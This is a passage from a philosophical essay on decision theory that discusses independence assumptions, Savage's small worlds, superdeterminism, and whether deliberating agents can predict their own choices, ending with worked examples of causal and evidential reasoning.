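Having the child raises average welfare in the top row and lowers it in the bottom row, even though the couple's choice has no influence on the Egyptians and is no evidence about them. The child adds 60 to total welfare in either case, so the couple could ignore the Egyptians if the total were what mattered.

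Now suppose the couple don't know which row is true, and let p be their probability for the top one. Having the child changes the average by 15/201 in the top row and by −10/201 in the bottom row, so the expected change is (25p − 10)/201, which is positive only if p is above 0.4. Independence lets the couple use the same p whether or not they have the child, but they still need a probability for the Egyptians' welfare.

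Parfit's objection should persuade anyone who thinks that people we can't affect have no bearing on whether to have a child. However, giving up the average view doesn't make all value additive. Rescuing a manuscript from a burning library is worth much more if no other copy survives. The rescuer can't affect the other libraries, but she has good reason to ask what is in them before deciding how much risk to take.

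### Small worlds for limited agents

Even when values do add up, nobody can list every possibility that bears on a choice. Savage thought it absurd to take "look before you leap" literally, because people would have to plan their whole lives in advance, with a response to everything they might learn. He contrasted it with "you can cross that bridge when you come to it", which is closer to what people do. They work on one small problem at a time and set the rest of the world aside. Savage described such problems as small worlds, each with a short list of coarse states.

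One of his examples is a man deciding whether to buy a sedan or a convertible. In the simplest model, each car is a guaranteed outcome with a known value. Suppose, to add some numbers, that the convertible is worth 10 to him and the sedan 8, so he should buy the convertible. But he may have to move to a rainy city, where the convertible would be worth only 2 and the sedan still 8. If the chance of moving is 30%, the convertible is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6, and he should buy the sedan. The simplest model ranks the cars correctly only if the chance of moving is below 25%.

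He could keep the small model and correct the convertible's value to 7.6. But to find that figure, he has to consider the very possibility he meant to ignore by using the small model.

A coarse model can also hide a dependence. Suppose a factory owner must release waste into a river on either Monday or Thursday. The town downstream will receive the same amount that week whichever day he picks. In a model with one figure for the week, the town's exposure is independent of his choice. But if children swim in the river on Thursdays, a model with daily figures would show that his choice matters a good deal.

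Savage knew that a small world could mislead. He thought that choosing a good one took judgement and experience, and that nobody could give complete and precise rules for it.

One way to decide when to stop adding detail is to weigh the expected benefit of further thought against the time and effort it takes. Suppose the man buying a car thinks an evening's research has a 10% chance of changing his choice, and that the change would be worth 2 to him on average. The research is then worth 0.2, and he should skip it if he values the evening more than that. This gives him a reason to use the small model even if it might be wrong. He still needs estimates of how often and how badly such models fail, and if he researched those too, he would never finish. Experience can supply these estimates for cars and umbrellas, but it helps less with a choice unlike any that people have made before, where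 a mistaken assumption is also hardest to notice.

### What experimenters have to assume

Shimony, Horne and Clauser argued in 1976 that science depends on assuming independence. Whenever experimenters select something at random, a sceptic can suppose that an event in the shared past controlled the selection. As Waegell and McQueen recount, the three physicists warned that anyone who took such suspicions seriously would have "abandoned in advance the whole enterprise of discovering the laws of nature".

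A drug trial, an example from Baas and Le Bihan, shows why the assumption of independence matters. Suppose the drug does nothing, and 500 of the 1,000 patients will recover anyway. If a coin toss decides who gets the drug, about 250 patients will recover in each group of 500. But if the coin is correlated with the patients' health, so that 300 of those who will recover end up in the drug group, the recovery rates will be 60% with the drug and 40% without it. The useless drug will look effective, and the researchers could not tell this result from a real effect from the recovery rates alone.

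Baas and Le Bihan add that scientists also rely on independence when they repeat an experiment or treat a system as isolated from its surroundings. They accuse superdeterminists of undermining their own evidence. The case for superdeterminism comes from the statistics of Bell experiments, and physicists interpret those statistics by assuming the kind of independence that superdeterminists reject.

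This argument shows that scientists need the assumption, but not that it is true everywhere. Hossenfelder (2020), in *Superdeterminism*, replies that scientists assume independence because doing so has let them explain many observations with few assumptions. Supposing that it fails in a drug trial would explain nothing, because that supposition can fit any data. It doesn't follow that independence also holds for quantum particles, where she thinks giving it up might let physicists explain more.

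Hossenfelder finds it extremely implausible that failures of independence at the quantum level would spread to mice and patients, since no other distinctively quantum behaviour does. She points to a model in which the failures disappear through decoherence, the process by which a quantum system comes to behave more like a classical one as it interacts with its surroundings. Waegell and McQueen report that the philosopher Eddy Chen also considered decoherence but concluded that it could not explain why the failures would stay at the quantum level.

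Baas and Le Bihan think a superdeterminist cannot plausibly confine violations of independence to Bell experiments. The devices that assign patients to groups in a clinical trial could also choose the settings in a Bell experiment. A superdeterminist would have to say either that something prevents physicists from using the devices this way, or that the devices stop being properly random when used this way. Baas and Le Bihan consider both answers ad hoc.

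Waegell and McQueen find a gap in this argument. An experimenter could use the *same* coin tosses to assign patients and to choose detector settings, and the tosses could be independent of the patients' health but correlated with the particles. This is logically consistent because independence is a relation between the tosses and another thing, not a property of the tosses alone. But they agree that superdeterminists still have to explain why the exceptions occur only in Bell experiments.

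Bell asked for less than perfect independence. In 1990 he wrote that he would expect a serious theory to allow complicated systems, such as computers, to supply variables "sufficiently free for the purpose at hand", though he had no theorem to prove it. For example, the starting number, or seed, of a computer's random number generator determines all its output. That output is free enough for a drug trial if the seed has no connection with the patients' health, but not for a lottery whose players could discover the seed.

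This defence has a more serious limit for someone making a personal decision. Researchers assign treatments by coin toss because they don't trust people's own choices to be independent of everything else. Patients who choose a treatment may be richer, sicker or more careful than those who refuse it, just as Fred's smoking may be linked to his genes. The success of randomised experiments is therefore a good reason to treat a coin toss as independent of a patient's health, but not to treat the patient's own decision that way.

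### Choosing an act and predicting it

A defence based on deliberation would cover personal decisions too. Levi's slogan is that deliberation crowds out prediction, meaning that an agent deciding what to do cannot also assign probabilities to what she will do. If her act is entirely up to her, it can seem that she should not treat it as a sign of anything in the past either. *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price 2019) quotes an earlier remark of Price's that "free actions are treated as probabilistically independent of everything except their effects".

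*Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (Levi 2007) supports the slogan with an argument about betting. Suppose an agent who prefers red wine to white can buy a bet that pays $10 if she chooses red. She can make sure she wins, so the bet is worth any price up to $10. If the highest price she would pay measures her probability, she must be certain that she will choose red. But Levi holds that an agent has to regard every one of her options as a serious possibility. If she is certain of red, white is no longer an option and she has nothing left to decide. He concludes that she should not assign a probability to either choice.

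Spohn argued for much the same conclusion in 1977, long before he defended taking one box. He thought nearly everyone would find it absurd to assign probabilities to things under one's own control. He and Levi also argue that such probabilities would be useless, since the agent chooses by comparing what each act would bring about, not by asking how likely she is to perform it.

In *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?* (2002), Rabinowicz criticises both arguments. In a passage that Liu and Price quote, he grants that betting prices stop measuring a probability when the offer of a bet changes it, but denies that this means the probability doesn't exist. A thermometer that heats the water gives a bad reading, but the water still had a temperature. Levi answers that he never called such probabilities incoherent. He allows that an agent may have them but considers them useless,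 because she cannot use them to work out expected values while she deliberates.

Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, thinks that people constantly assign probabilities to choices they have not yet made. Someone torn between two job offers learns that one university has raised its salary by $10,000. She naturally becomes more confident that she will accept that offer, although she is still undecided. In another example, someone studies an unnamed person's decision and estimates what that person will do, then discovers that she is the person. It would be strange if she then had to give up her estimates.

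Hájek also denies that an agent who is certain about her choice has nothing to decide. A diner may be certain that she won't order a shot of petrol and still be able to order one. She may also be certain that she will make the rational choice but still have to work out which one it is.

Joyce takes a position between Levi's and Hájek's. He thinks a deliberating agent does have beliefs about what she will choose, but these beliefs are unusual because holding them can make them true. As she leans toward ordering red wine, she becomes more confident that she will order it, and her growing confidence is evidence that she will. She may therefore ignore older evidence, such as a long record of ordering white. Joyce agrees with Levi that "I will probably do this, so I should" is bad reasoning.

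In *Heart of DARCness*, Liu and Price (2019) conclude that much of the dispute is about words. Joyce describes an agent as having a belief about her choice, and the philosopher Frank Ramsey would have called the same state an intention. On either description, she can set aside evidence about what she is likely to do. Liu and Price explain what they think is right in Levi's slogan by a comparison with belief. Someone who wants to know whether she believes it is raining considers the weather, not her own mind. Similarly, someone who wants to know what she will do considers what to do.

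Even if Levi is right, his claim doesn't establish independence. An agent with no probability for her own act can still have probabilities *given* the act. Ramsey wrote in 1929 that someone can have a degree of belief in q given p without a definite degree of belief in p. In Newcomb's problem, she might think the million is 90% likely to be there if she takes one box and 10% likely if she takes both, without predicting which she will do. The evidential rule requires no other probabilities. Levi accepts theories that rank acts by the probabilities of their consequences given each act. He rejects Jeffrey's theory because it also assigns probabilities to the acts.

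Levi has a separate reason for thinking that Newcomb's problem is not a proper decision. As in the earlier example of 1,000 people, he takes the predictor's record to give the probability of the choice given the prediction. To get the probability of the prediction given the choice, the agent also needs a probability for the prediction itself. Together with the record, that determines a probability for her own choice, which Levi's thesis rules out.

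Levi's thesis that an agent cannot assign probabilities to his own choice also causes trouble for the independence assumption. Hájek imagines someone who believes that his twin will choose exactly as he does. Any probability he gives to the twin's choice is then also a probability for his own, so the thesis would rule out both. But a causal decision theorist normally treats the twin's choice as independent by giving it a fixed probability. Without that probability, she can still use dominance when one act is better whatever the twin does, but she cannot calculate an expected value when neither act dominates.

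Deliberation would be a better defence if it broke the correlation between the act and the distant region. Joyce (2007), in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, argues that deliberating agents can create evidence that outweighs earlier correlations between acts and states. Huttegger, in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, argues that some rational ways of deliberating break such correlations, so that the evidential rule agrees with the causal one. Deliberation could plausibly break a correlation that comes from a gene producing a craving, but much less plausibly one between an agent and its exact copy, which would deliberate in the same way.

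### A checklist for particular decisions

Since none of these defences covers every choice, an agent has to look at the decision in front of her. She can do so in this order:

1. List the distant regions that matter, and estimate the local difference between the acts.
2. Ask whether an act could influence any of the regions, and whether there is evidence about the direction. If there is, multiply each change in probability by the value at stake and compare the total with the local difference.
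3. Look for a predictor, a copy or a common cause that links the choice to a region. If there is one, ask whether the choice would reveal anything the agent doesn't already know.
4. Ask whether the payoff depends on the laws of nature, the exact state of the past or measurements on entangled particles.
5. If the region passes these checks, ask whether it affects how much the local outcomes are worth. If it does, keep it in the table with the same probabilities for every act. Otherwise, drop it.

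A woman in Leeds is deciding whether to pay for a non-refundable holiday. Her sister in Sydney is about to have an operation with a 90% chance of success. The sister's health matters far more to her than any holiday. Booking might eventually disturb the air in Sydney, but she has no reason to think this would help or harm the operation. She would be more likely to book after good news from the surgeon, but she has already heard the surgeon's news, so she learns nothing more about the operation from booking. The payoff doesn't depend on anything in the fourth step.

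The operation affects the value of the holiday, however. The holiday is worth 8 if the operation succeeds and −2 if it fails, because she would cancel and lose her money. Staying at home is worth 3 either way. Booking has an expected value of 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × (−2) = 7, so she should book. She can leave the value of her sister's recovery out of the calculation because it is the same under both acts, but she still needs the probability of recovery. If that probability were below 50%, she should stay at home.

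The same steps give a less comfortable result for a customer whose bank has offered her a $100 voucher. Last week the bank forecast whether she would take the voucher, and if it forecast that she would decline, it approved a $10,000 bonus to arrive tomorrow. These forecasts are right 80% of the time, whichever choice a customer makes.

Her choice can't influence last week's decision, but she should check whether the bank could still reverse it. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that the bank approved the bonus. If claiming the voucher has a 2% chance of cancelling an approved bonus, it costs her 0.02 × 0.5 × $10,000 = $100 on average, as much as the voucher is worth. If the chance of cancellation is above 2%, she should decline under the causal rule too.

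If she is sure that the bank's decision is final, the third step still reveals a link between her choice and the bonus. The bonus is 80% likely if she declines the voucher and 20% likely if she claims it, a difference of $6,000 in expected value. The link would disappear if the bank based its forecasts only on age and she knew what it forecast for people her age. Otherwise, the two rules disagree. Under the causal rule, she should claim the voucher because she will be $100 better off whatever the bank decided, while under the evidential rule she should decline it because declining has an expected value of $8,000, compared with $2,100 for claiming.
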